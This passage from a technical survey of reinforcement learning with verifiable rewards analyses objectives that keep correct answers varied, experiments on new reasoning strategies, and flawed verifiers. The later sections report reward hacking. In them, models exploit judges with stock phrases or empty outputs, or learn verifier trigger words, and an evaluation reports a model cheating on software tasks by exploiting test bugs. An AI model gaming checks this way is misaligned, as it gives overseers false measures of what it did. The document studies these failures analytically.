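| F-GRPO | the weight of each prompt | as in the reference model, given a KL penalty |
| RAPO | the reference model in the penalty | as in the reweighted reference model |
| Bonus for unlikely proofs | the reward of each pass | flatter |
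| Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization | the distribution over passing outputs | equal |

DPH-RL replaces the reverse-KL penalty with a mass-covering one, such as forward KL. As GX-Chen and colleagues showed for forward KL, this doesn't alter the target's mix of passing outputs. More generally, for any penalty of the form $\beta\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ with a smooth, strictly convex $f$, the optimum sets

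$$v(y) - \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) = \lambda$$

for every output with positive probability, where $\lambda$ is a constant. All passing outputs have the same $v$, so they all get the same multiplier. What DPH-RL can change is how strongly training resists losing a rare answer along the way. With forward KL, the price is more failures at the same $\beta$.

The pass@k objective rises little when a model improves on a problem it already solves reliably. In the Lean experiment, the success rates on eight problems that the reference model solved at least 80% of the time fell below 80% after pass@k training, and overall pass@1 barely changed. That run used only 16 problems per step, about a third of the training set in total. But the run with a bonus for unlikely proofs used the same batches and gained 12 points of pass@1, so the small number of problems can't fully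 explain the small change in pass@1.

F-GRPO gives less weight to prompts that the model already passes most of the time. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) reports that F-GRPO's developers found these easy prompts cause the strongest concentration on a few correct answers. Scaling the reward for a whole prompt changes the effective $\beta$ but treats all of that prompt's passing outputs alike. With no KL penalty, the scaling only influences which model training approaches, among those that always pass. Giving easy prompts less weight also slows progress on those that are nearly solved.

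RAPO reweights the reference model. The optimum is a tilted version of the reweighted model, so it has a flatter mix of passing outputs only if the weights favour those that were rare. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) make the reward graded by adding a bonus for unlikely proofs, so that less likely passing proofs in a group get a higher reward. On Lean, this bonus gave nearly the same result as α-DPG at $\alpha=0.9$, although the two methods have different targets. The scores after 200 steps are weak evidence of which target a method would eventually reach.

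UCPO, a method from Lochab and colleagues, departs furthest from the filtered model. It adds a penalty to GRPO for uneven probabilities among correct answers, which shifts reinforcement from common correct answers to rare ones. Lochab and colleagues defend equal probabilities partly because they make the model more robust. In the five-output model, if a change in conditions makes one of the three passing outputs fail, an even split keeps 67% of its successes, while the filtered model may keep only 56%.

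The second argument for equal weights is that they maximise reward plus a small entropy bonus, scaled by $\tau$. The paper states this as exact for small enough $\tau$, which is slightly too strong. The optimum is proportional to $e^{v(y)/\tau}$, so failures keep some probability at every positive $\tau$, and the successes share all the probability equally only in the limit $\tau \to 0$. This is the tilted distribution again, with a uniform distribution in place of the reference model. UCPO's target is therefore uniformly random text conditioned on success.

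Taken literally, giving every passing text equal probability would be a bad target for a language model. Long texts far outnumber short ones, so most passing texts would be correct solutions padded with irrelevant text. Lochab and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis of collapse by treating all solutions that use the same strategy as one output. In training, UCPO avoids it by reweighting only the correct answers that the model actually samples. Even so, making the probabilities more equal discards the reference model's information about which solutions are natural. It would also favour rare solutions that pass despite flawed reasoning, which matters more for verifiers that check only the final answer than for Lean.

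Lochab and colleagues report better pass@k and similar pass@1 across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five mathematics benchmarks. The largest gain was 10 points of pass@64 on AIME 2024, or three of its 30 problems. The variety of equations in correct answers rose by up to 45%. They also ran a small simulation with three correct outputs, in which GRPO started from equal probabilities but still collapsed onto one output at random. The exact gradient would have kept the probabilities equal, so sampling noise alone broke the tie. A better target won't help unless the training method can correct the imbalances this noise creates.

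## Experiments that report new strategies

The Lean results and most of the mathematics results fit sharpening. Other experiments report that models trained with RLVR solve problems that the starting model fails in hundreds or thousands of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR gives models new capabilities. The most carefully controlled of these experiments used a model trained from scratch, so the researchers knew exactly what data it had been trained on.

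### A grammar with known rules

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial language with 20 symbols. A rule such as b → dff expands the symbol b into the string dff, and the reverse step contracts dff to b. No two rules share a right-hand side, so a contraction is never ambiguous. They pretrained a 12-layer transformer on random chains of single expansions and contractions. They then used GRPO to teach it to contract a long word, step by step, to the one symbol it was expanded from.

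The reward was 1 if the output was a well-formed chain ending in the right symbol, and 0 otherwise. Outputs could be at most 256 tokens long. At difficulty 1, the shortest solution by single steps fits within this limit. At difficulty 2 it is one step too long, and each further level adds one more step, so the harder problems need shortcuts. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, a model could go from bae to a in one rewrite, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro contraction. A parallel contraction applies two or more independent rules at once. The pretraining data contained no examples of either shortcut. GRPO training used difficulties 1 to 3, and the test included difficulties 4 and 5.

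| Attempts per problem | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulties 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
| 256 | 8 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
| 1,024 | 10 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 32 |

These are the test problems that the pretrained model solved. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that after GRPO, the model could reliably solve problems from the hardest groups within 16 attempts. Rejection fine-tuning on the same prompts improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it fell furthest behind GRPO on the hardest problems.

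The researchers could check every rewrite against the rules. At first, successful outputs consisted mostly of single steps. Macro contractions started to become more common around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions appeared later. By the end of training, most of the macros the model used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing shortcuts instead of finding a new one each time.

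Whether shortcuts emerged depended on the pretraining data. When contractions were rare, GRPO never reliably produced macros. Abdulsalam and colleagues then made contractions more frequent but scattered them, so that one seldom followed another. This barely helped, although a model that had seen about as many contractions in longer unbroken sequences did learn macros. Practice at several contractions in a row seems to have made the shortcuts reachable.

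### Why rejection fine-tuning levelled off

Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how GRPO uses failures. Suppose two of four outputs pass, and a false rewrite appears in one of the passes and both failures. GRPO makes this rewrite less likely because it is more common among failures than among passes. Rejection fine-tuning ignores the failures and trains on the passing output that contains the rewrite.

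This is right for a single batch, but the difference disappears on average. For any network and any one prompt with success rate $\mu$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pass}}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)] + (1-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)] = 0,$$

because the model's probabilities always sum to one. Raising the probability of passes and lowering that of failures are therefore, on average, the same direction. Abdulsalam and colleagues accept that the two methods agree in the limit of unlimited samples and tiny steps. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't separate them much either. With groups of four, its average update is 1.6 to 1.7 times as large as that of rejection fine-tuning at every success rate, so it hardly shifts effort between easy and hard prompts.

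The plateau must then come from noise or from the repeated use of small samples. For example, when all four outputs pass, GRPO makes no reward-driven update, but rejection fine-tuning still trains the model to copy them, including any false steps. Running rejection fine-tuning with much larger groups would test this.

### Boolean circuits in a pretrained model

A macro in the grammar is a fixed string, so the model might have memorised a list of them. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify Boolean circuits whose variable names changed from problem to problem. They replaced the names of logic gates with meaningless tokens and fine-tuned the model on examples that removed one gate at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only the final answer, with a limit of 128 tokens.

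The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose single-step solutions fit within the limit. It rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits in each of the four harder groups, with 16 attempts per circuit. The researchers counted a solution only if every step was valid. Every success in these groups used at least one macro.

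| Shortcut | Needed during GRPO training? | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not-Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The third row is the best evidence that the model learned an operation and not just a set of strings. But Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included Boolean algebra, so GRPO might have linked the disguised gates to identities the model had already learned. The last row is some evidence against this, because it is the absorption law, which a model relying on textbook identities should have used at least once.

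A related paper, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning to compose functions then composed more functions than it had seen together in training, and that next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the experiment started from a large pretrained model, which may already have had some support for composition. The same objection applies to their own circuit experiment but not to their grammar experiment.

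### What a thousand failures establish

According to some theoretical arguments, RLVR cannot produce anything to which the base model gives zero probability. This is true but rules out very little, because an ordinary language model gives every text some probability. So does a generator that picks each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 150,000. Conditioned on passing, this generator would solve every solvable problem, and its divergence from the unconditioned generator would be at most about 12 nats per token. The claim that a solution was already in the base model is therefore informative only if it includes a number, such as how many samples it takes to find the solution.

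On difficulties 4 and 5 of the grammar, the pretrained model failed all 32,768 attempts, so its average success rate on those problems is below about one in 11,000 at 95% confidence. For a prompt with that rate, conditioning on success requires a KL divergence of 9.3 nats from the pretrained model. The true rate may be far lower, but the researchers used a KL coefficient of 0.001, at which the exact optimum would pass almost every time even with a starting rate of $10^{-100}$. Going from no passes in 1,024 attempts to reliable success is therefore compatible with conditioning.

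The shift to macros is also compatible with conditioning. On the harder problems, chains of single steps run past the token limit and fail, so the filtered model would use shortcuts every time. But conditioning does not obviously predict that the shortcuts would be valid. The reward ignored the rules of the grammar, so a model that jumped straight from the word to one of the 20 symbols at random would pass about once in 20 attempts. If most of the pretrained model's rare passes on hard problems were jumps like this, the filtered model would mostly jump too. GRPO instead kept invalid rewrites rare, which resembles the shift toward sound reasoning that Wen and colleagues measured in mathematics. The pretrained model passed the hardest problems too rarely for anyone to tell from its samples how many of its passes were valid.

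A solution could have had zero probability under the sampler used during GRPO, which chose from only the five most likely tokens at each position. A solution that needed a lower-ranked token at any position could not appear until updates from other outputs had moved that token into the top five. If this were true of every solution to a problem, the success rate under that sampler would be exactly zero, and conditioning the sampler's distribution on success would be undefined. Training could still reach a solution, because updates can change which tokens are in the top five.

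### Reaching a rare solution in stages

At a pass rate of $s = 0.000001$, only about one in 3,900 batches of 256 samples contains a pass, so training on that problem alone would hardly ever find a solution to reinforce. The expected number of samples needed to find a pass grows in proportion to $1/s$. The KL divergence required for full conditioning grows only with the logarithm of $1/s$, and is just 13.8 nats here.

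Suppose the solution needs three separate skills, and the starting model gets each one right 1% of the time. Other prompts in the training set need only one of the skills. About 8% of groups of eight on those prompts contain a pass, so training can raise the success rate on each skill to, say, 50%. If the skills carry over, the model now solves the original problem 12.5% of the time, and about two thirds of the groups on that problem contain a pass.

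Nothing about the distance has changed, since $\log(1/s)$ is still 13.8 nats, or three times 4.6. But the search has become much cheaper. If a divergence of $D$ nats splits into $n$ equal stages, finding a first pass at each stage takes about

$$n\,e^{D/n}$$

samples in total instead of $e^{D}$, which here is 300 instead of a million. This only works if training on one prompt improves the model on another, and the exact result for separate prompts is silent about that. The mix of difficulties in the grammar experiment may have provided such stages: 60% of the training problems were solvable by single steps, and a macro discovered on one of these could later shorten a problem that was too long.

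### Partial credit before pass-or-fail

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built the stages into the reward in *RL Grokking Recipe* (ICLR 2026). They invented a small programming language based on Manufactoria, a Flash game from 2010 in which players route robots according to coloured tape. In the family of problems they studied most closely, the model must write a program that accepts any tape containing a given pattern, such as one blue square followed by three red ones. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts.

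GRPO made no progress with a pass-or-fail reward. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward, starting from a checkpoint of this run. Fewer than 1% of programs passed for about 450 steps, and then the rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model reached 100% on test problems.

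The sampling budget helps explain the long wait. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 outputs each, or 768 programs. At a constant success rate of 0.01%, GRPO would sample about one passing program every 13 steps, or about 35 in 450 steps. At a rate of one in a million, the first pass would take about 1,300 steps on average. The warm-up therefore only had to raise the rate enough to produce an occasional pass. Storing successful programs and adding them to later groups made the jump come sooner, which fits this explanation, although the model then converged more slowly.

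Partial credit during the warm-up doesn't change the optimum in the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. Every program that passes all the tests gets a reward of exactly 1, so the optimum keeps the starting model's relative odds among them. The partly correct programs lose all their probability in the limit, which leaves the starting model conditioned on passing, as with pass-or-fail rewards. The warm-up affects only whether training can reach that limit.

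Sun and colleagues print examples suggesting that the model already had the general approach before training and lacked only the execution, although they take the result as proof that reinforcement learning can discover strategies that the base model could not execute. In one example out of many, the task was to detect blue-red-red-red. The starting model's plan already used a finite-state machine that tracks how much of the pattern has been seen, but its program wrongly rejected a tape as soon as one square broke the pattern. The trained model's program instead went back to the right earlier state.

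The warm-up was not enough for a harder family, in which the program must put a pattern at the front of the tape. Partial credit rose a little, but no program ever passed. For the pattern-detection task, an intermediate stage of training on matching regular expressions could replace the warm-up, but a stage of similar difficulty on comparing binary numbers could not. This fits the account of rare solutions as combinations of skills, since matching regular expressions requires the same kind of pattern tracking as the task.

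### Resetting the reference model

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is often cited as evidence that RLVR expands what a model can do if training lasts long enough. According to Sun and colleagues, the problems it became able to solve were mainly puzzles on which the starting model did badly. But Yang found that in competition mathematics, the ProRL model gained the ability to solve fewer problems than it lost the ability to solve.

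In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe a follow-up. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's outputs and trained it for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They trained in eight stages, with a KL coefficient of 0.0001. When the validation scores dropped or stopped improving, they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the trained model and cleared the optimiser's stored averages. In one case this reversed a sharp fall in programming scores.

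If every stage reaches its optimum, $n$ stages with resets end at a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{nv/\beta}$, because the exponents add. A single run at $\beta/n$ has the same optimum, so resets don't open up places that the original reference would have kept out of reach. The limit is still the original model conditioned on passing. At a coefficient of 0.0001, the optimum of one run already multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{10{,}000}$, so resets can hardly be needed to raise those odds further. Their benefit must come from changing the path of training, for example by removing a penalty that had begun to dominate the updates.

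In practice, training stages stop before the optimum, and resetting the reference at that point can do lasting harm. In the five-output model, the ordinary gradient has nearly halved output 1's share of the passing probability by the time 90% of outputs pass. A KL penalty toward the original reference would still pull that share back up, but after a reset the penalty pulls the model toward the distorted proportions instead.

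The main gains reported in *Scaling Up RL* are also weak evidence of new strategies. Scores on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points, far more than in any other area, but the starting model had often failed even simple arithmetic because it put its answers inside the wrong markers. On harder puzzle categories, such as games, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. Some of the rewards were also graded rather than pass-or-fail. The scores are averages over 16 samples, so they don't show whether training made a rare solution common or produced one that was effectively absent before.

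### A curriculum with a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* combines reinforcement learning with solutions from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, the researchers sampled 256 answers from the model for every training problem to find problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 of the teacher's worked solutions and ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models.

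In 538 cases, a starting model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. After training, 226 of these became solvable, while 38 previously solvable cases became unsolved. Chance alone would move some problems in each direction, since a model with a 0.4% success rate fails all 256 attempts about a third of the time. But it would move roughly equal numbers each way, so most of the gain is probably real. Three Qwen models showed the same pattern on their training problems, where 142 became solvable and 24 became unsolved.

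The totals should be treated with some caution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the problem-level count gives 86 unsolved test problems before training, but the benchmark scores imply only 53. Another starting model, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, solved just 15% of MATH500 on the first attempt, which is very low for a model built for such problems. Many sound solutions may have been marked wrong because they exceeded a length limit or didn't match a strict answer format. If so, learning to meet those requirements would look like an expansion of reasoning.

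Even at face value, the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning alone goes beyond conditioning, because the teacher's solutions change the reference distribution before GRPO starts. The relevant target is the fine-tuned model conditioned on passing. A comparison with fine-tuning alone would show how much GRPO added. The teacher provides a stage in the sense used above. If it raises a success rate from one in a million to 1%, GRPO can raise it further with ordinary group sizes.

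### An account with two stages

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the reports of shrinkage and expansion. On their account, training first strengthens good answers that the model samples often, while better but rare answers stay rare or become rarer. Once a common answer has nearly all the probability, its probability stops growing. If training continues, a better answer that the model occasionally samples then scores above average and starts to displace the common one.

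The demonstration by Yao and colleagues has three possible answers. A common answer has a 98% probability and earns a reward of 0.8, while a rare one has a 2% probability and earns 1, so the average reward is 0.804. The common answer is slightly below average and the rare one is well above it, so training makes the rare one more likely. With a pass-or-fail reward, both answers would earn 1, which would also be the average, so nothing would change. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards should be 0 or 1, but argue that the ratios GRPO uses to correct for slightly outdated samples create differences between correct answers. Those ratios compensate for how the samples were drawn and don't give any correct answer a lasting advantage over another.

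The account works better for choices within an output. If a common method leads to a pass 60% of the time and a rare one 95% of the time, the choice of method has a graded value, the chance of passing, even though the final verdict is only pass or fail. The rare method can overtake the common one later in training if the model can't learn to carry out the common one just as reliably. Long problems in the grammar are a clear case, because single steps can never fit within the limit, and macros overtook them there after a long delay.

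Yao and colleagues propose updating only on outputs that score below average, to make training longer and more varied. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the number of AIME 2025 problems solved within 256 attempts from 14 to 20 of 30, while ordinary GRPO left it at 14. Learning from failures alone moves the model in the same average direction on each prompt as learning from passes alone, by the identity given earlier, so the extra variety must come from less noise, a different weighting of prompts, or GRPO's clipping. Under ordinary GRPO, the model's entropy fell sharply and did not recover, so that run showed no sign of the second stage.

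### What would count as a new strategy

Counting the starting model's failures can't show that a strategy is new, but researchers can estimate very small success rates by sampling from the trained model and asking how likely the starting model was to write the same outputs. For a strategy $A$, the starting model's probability of passing by means of it is

$$s_A = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,v(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ uses } A]\right].$$

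The indicator matters because a strategy can be worded in many ways, and the probability of any single text is tiny. The estimate tends to be too low if the trained model writes only a few of those wordings. Even so, the estimate would distinguish a strategy that the starting model uses once in 100,000 attempts from one that it would not produce in the lifetime of the universe. The second strategy would be new in practice, even though conditioning could in principle have produced it.

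To contradict conditioning directly, an experiment needs prompts that the model can solve in more than one way. In the grammar, these are the problems of difficulty 1, where single steps and macros both pass. Conditioning keeps the odds between them fixed. If macros made up 1% of the starting model's passing outputs on such a problem and 60% of the trained model's, their odds would have risen about 150-fold, and the trained model could not be the starting model conditioned on success. Ordinary gradient ascent on separate outputs would not explain the change either, because it favours the passing outputs that were already common. On longer problems, where only shortcuts can pass, conditioning would predict an equally large rise in macros.

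## Verifiers that accept wrong answers

A verifier can accept a wrong output. Training on its verdicts conditions the reference model on acceptance, so the filtered model keeps every wrong output that the verifier accepts, including lucky guesses.

### The share of accepted outputs that are right

Suppose a fraction $q$ of the reference model's outputs to a prompt are right. The verifier always gives the same output the same verdict, but it accepts a share $f$ of the wrong outputs (false positives) and rejects a share $m$ of the right ones (false negatives). The success rate is then

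$$s = (1-m)\,q + f\,(1-q),$$

and the share of right outputs in the filtered model is $(1-m)\,q/s$. If the verifier accepts every right output and 1% of the wrong ones, the share depends heavily on how hard the prompt is.

| Right outputs in the reference model | Right outputs in the filtered model |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

Doctors meet the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. Conditioning multiplies the odds that an output is right by $(1-m)/f$, which is 100 here. If those odds start at one in a thousand, most of the outputs the verifier accepts are still wrong. False negatives matter much less, since a verifier that also rejected 14% of right outputs would only lower the factor to 86.

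In practice a developer sees only the pass rate. Solving the first equation for $q$ gives the share of right outputs in terms of $s$:

$$\frac{(1-m)(s-f)}{s\,(1-m-f)}.$$

When the pass rate is barely above the false-positive rate, almost every pass is false.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that the mix of right and wrong accepted outputs for a given prompt is the same at every $\beta$, but the mix pooled over prompts can change. For example, if we pool the outputs for one prompt from the first row of the table and one from the last, about 3% of the accepted outputs are wrong before training, because nearly all of the passes come from the easy prompt. After exact conditioning, every output for both prompts passes, and 46% of the accepted outputs are wrong. A researcher who tracked only the pooled figure might conclude that the model had learned to exploit the verifier, although the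 mix for each prompt had not changed.

Even with a flawed verifier, conditioning makes right outputs 90 times as common in the last row. On prompts where the verifier accepts right outputs at a higher rate than wrong ones, the exact optimum at every $\beta$ gives right outputs at least their original probability. The guarantee about pass@k therefore extends to true success on these prompts.

If the answer key is wrong, the filtered model always gives the wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment that replaced correct labels with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The wrong labels also lowered pass@k below the base model's for every $k$ above 1. The exact optimum does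 allow this kind of narrowing.

### Random verdicts

Some verifiers give the same output different verdicts on different runs. A language model acting as judge may sample its verdict, and a program may exceed a time limit on some runs but not others. Let $v(y)$ now be the probability that the verifier accepts output $y$. Conditioning on acceptance weights each output by $v(y)$. The average reward of $y$ is also $v(y)$, so the KL-penalised optimum instead weights it by $\exp(v(y)/\beta)$.

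The table gives the factor by which an output that always passes gains on one that passes only sometimes.

| The other output passes | Conditioning | Optimum at $\beta=0.1$ | Optimum at $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 1.05 | 1.65 | 148 |
| 50% of the time | 2 | 148 | $5\times10^{21}$ |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the outputs with the highest chance of acceptance receive all the probability, as the top-scoring outputs do under any graded reward. The conditioning description therefore fails for random verdicts. To make the optimum match that description, we would have to reward each output with $\log v(y)$ and set $\beta=1$. Levine's framework uses this kind of reward.

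The difference can be an advantage. Suppose the verifier's errors are fresh coin tosses, so that it accepts any right output with probability $1-m$ and any wrong one with probability $f$. The optimum then multiplies the odds of right against wrong by

$$e^{J/\beta}, \qquad J = 1-m-f.$$

This is the optimum for a perfect verifier with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta/J$. If $J$ is positive, this optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on the answer being correct as $\beta$ approaches zero.

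Two verifiers with the same error rate can lead to very different optima. Suppose one output in a thousand is right on some prompt, and a verifier always accepts the same 1% of wrong outputs. Those outputs earn a reward of 1, the same as right outputs, so the filtered model is right only 9% of the time. If the verifier instead accepts each wrong output at random 1% of the time, every wrong output earns 0.01 on average, and the optimum at $\beta=0.01$ is almost always right.

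Random errors do weaken the reward relative to the penalty. If the verifier flips 30% of its verdicts, $J$ is 0.4. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy then answers the same prompt correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 96% without errors. At $\beta=0.001$, the flips would make almost no difference.

### Measured error rates

Rule-based checkers, which compare a final answer with an answer key, mostly err by rejecting right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are right, but that the checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, usually rejected because the answer was in an unexpected language, format or notation. Settings make a large difference, with four configurations of popular checkers accepting from 53.8% to 95.2% of a set of rewritten answers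 that were all mathematically equivalent to the key. Checkers do sometimes accept wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

Model judges accept wrong answers more often than rule-based checkers do. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat false positives and false negatives as separate noise rates. On MATH-500, their rule-based checker had no false positives, while their model judge accepted a third of wrong answers. Some judges also accept responses that contain only a stock phrase or a single symbol. Averaged over several such responses, the false-positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

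Unit tests accept programs that fail on cases nobody tested. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, a search allowed several attempts found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests. Tests written by language models can also reject correct programs. In one set, 61.9% of the tests rejected the correct repair.

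The last two columns below show the results of applying the formula for fixed errors to some of these rates. The MBPP calculation assumes that the 15.3% is accurate and that the tests accept every correct program.

| Verifier | Wrong accepted | Right rejected | Share right if 50% of outputs are | Share right if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 100% | 100% |
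| Reward model AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | 97% | 23% |
| Unit tests, MBPP | 15.3% | – | 87% | 6% |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 71% | 2% |

AceMath-7B-RM rejects far more right answers than the MBPP tests are assumed to, but a smaller share of its filtered model's answers are wrong. These error rates are only rough guides, because researchers measured nearly all of them on a fixed set of outputs, and the rates can change with the model that writes the outputs. As the model writing the answers got stronger, one judge without an answer key went from accepting 32% of wrong answers to 83%.

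### Training with known errors

In experiments, random errors have roughly the effect expected from $J$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO as competition among recurring ways of answering, and predicts that right answers spread if $J$ is positive and die out if it is negative. Its programming experiments with artificial noise reproduced the boundary at $J=0$. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with clean verdicts. At $J=0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The exact optimum depends only on $J$, so if the gap between the last two scores is not due to chance, it comes from the training algorithm. It may arise because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which boosts the signal most when rewards are rare.

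Another experiment flipped every verdict on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with no verdicts flipped. If the verdicts stayed flipped on the same questions throughout training, the optimum for each one alone would be the reference model conditioned on being wrong, so the network must have carried over what it learned from the other 60%. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant and collapsed when the verdicts on 30% of the questions were flipped.

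Errors that the model can learn to trigger do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted wrong answers containing a particular word. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the trigger was an opening phrase, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. This last result fits the exponential weights better than conditioning, which would give wrong answers with that trigger half the weight of right answers.

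The collapse to 0.6% is harder to explain with either formula. If the verifier still accepted every right answer, the exact optimum would have been right at least as often as the starting model. Ordinary gradient ascent has no such guarantee, as the five-output model shows. Suppose output 2, the most common of the three passing outputs, is actually wrong. The earlier calculations for training without a KL penalty then give these rates of true success:

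| Verifier's pass rate | True success, natural gradient | True success, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference) | 28% | 28% |
| 90% | 50% | 39% |
| 99% | 55% | 21% |
| 99.9% | 56% | 6% |

The natural gradient moves towards the filtered model, which is right 56% of the time. Under the ordinary gradient, true success rises at first, then falls below its starting value while the reward keeps improving. If the rare output 1 were the wrong one, the ordinary gradient would nearly eliminate the error, whereas the filtered model would keep it at 20%. So whether training amplifies an accepted error can depend on how common the error was at the start.

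The order in which a model finds passing outputs also matters in real runs. When a model judge supplied the reward on MATH problems, five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge to reject the known tricks prevented these collapses, although a new search found other tricks that still worked. Unit tests that accepted some wrong programs did much less harm. On MBPP, they inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and the probability of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. A mistake that happens to pass one problem's tests is unlikely to pass another's, so a network learns little from it that it can reuse.

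Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive general conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. They also prove that the data available during training are not, in general, enough to detect accepted errors. For example, a pass rate of 1.1% could come from a perfect verifier on a prompt where 1.1% of answers are right, or from a verifier with a 1% false-positive rate on a prompt where 0.1% are right. The model's outputs and the verifier's verdicts could be identical in both cases. Moya and colleagues therefore add audits that check whether some outputs are correct, and use the results to correct the training step. At the current model, if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward for errors, it makes accepted errors rarer and right outputs more common.

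### Two scores for one model

An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how far passing a verifier can differ from doing the task as intended. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

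| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first and last rows use the same attempts but differ by a factor of more than 20. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, and 270 hours is well beyond the range in which the task suite is reliable. The lowest figure may also understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

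METR measured a finished model, so its result does not show that RLVR caused the cheating. METR notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. But the formula suggests that a training verifier that accepted such tricks would do the most harm on the longest tasks, where honest solutions are rarest and exploits would therefore make up the largest share of passes. Rewarding exploits may also change how the model behaves on other tasks.

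### Rewards from a coin toss

If a coin toss decides whether each output passes, every output has the same chance of acceptance. Neither conditioning on a pass nor applying the exponential weights then changes the distribution over outputs, so the exact optimum at any $\beta$ above zero is the reference model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found in *Spurious Rewards* that 300 steps of GRPO with such a reward raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 70.8%.

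They compared several rewards. Lambert, a co-author, listed somewhat different gains in an earlier Interconnects post, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

| What earned a reward | Gain in the paper | Gain in the post |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 points | 24.6 points |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 points | 23.2 points |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 points | 21.2 points |
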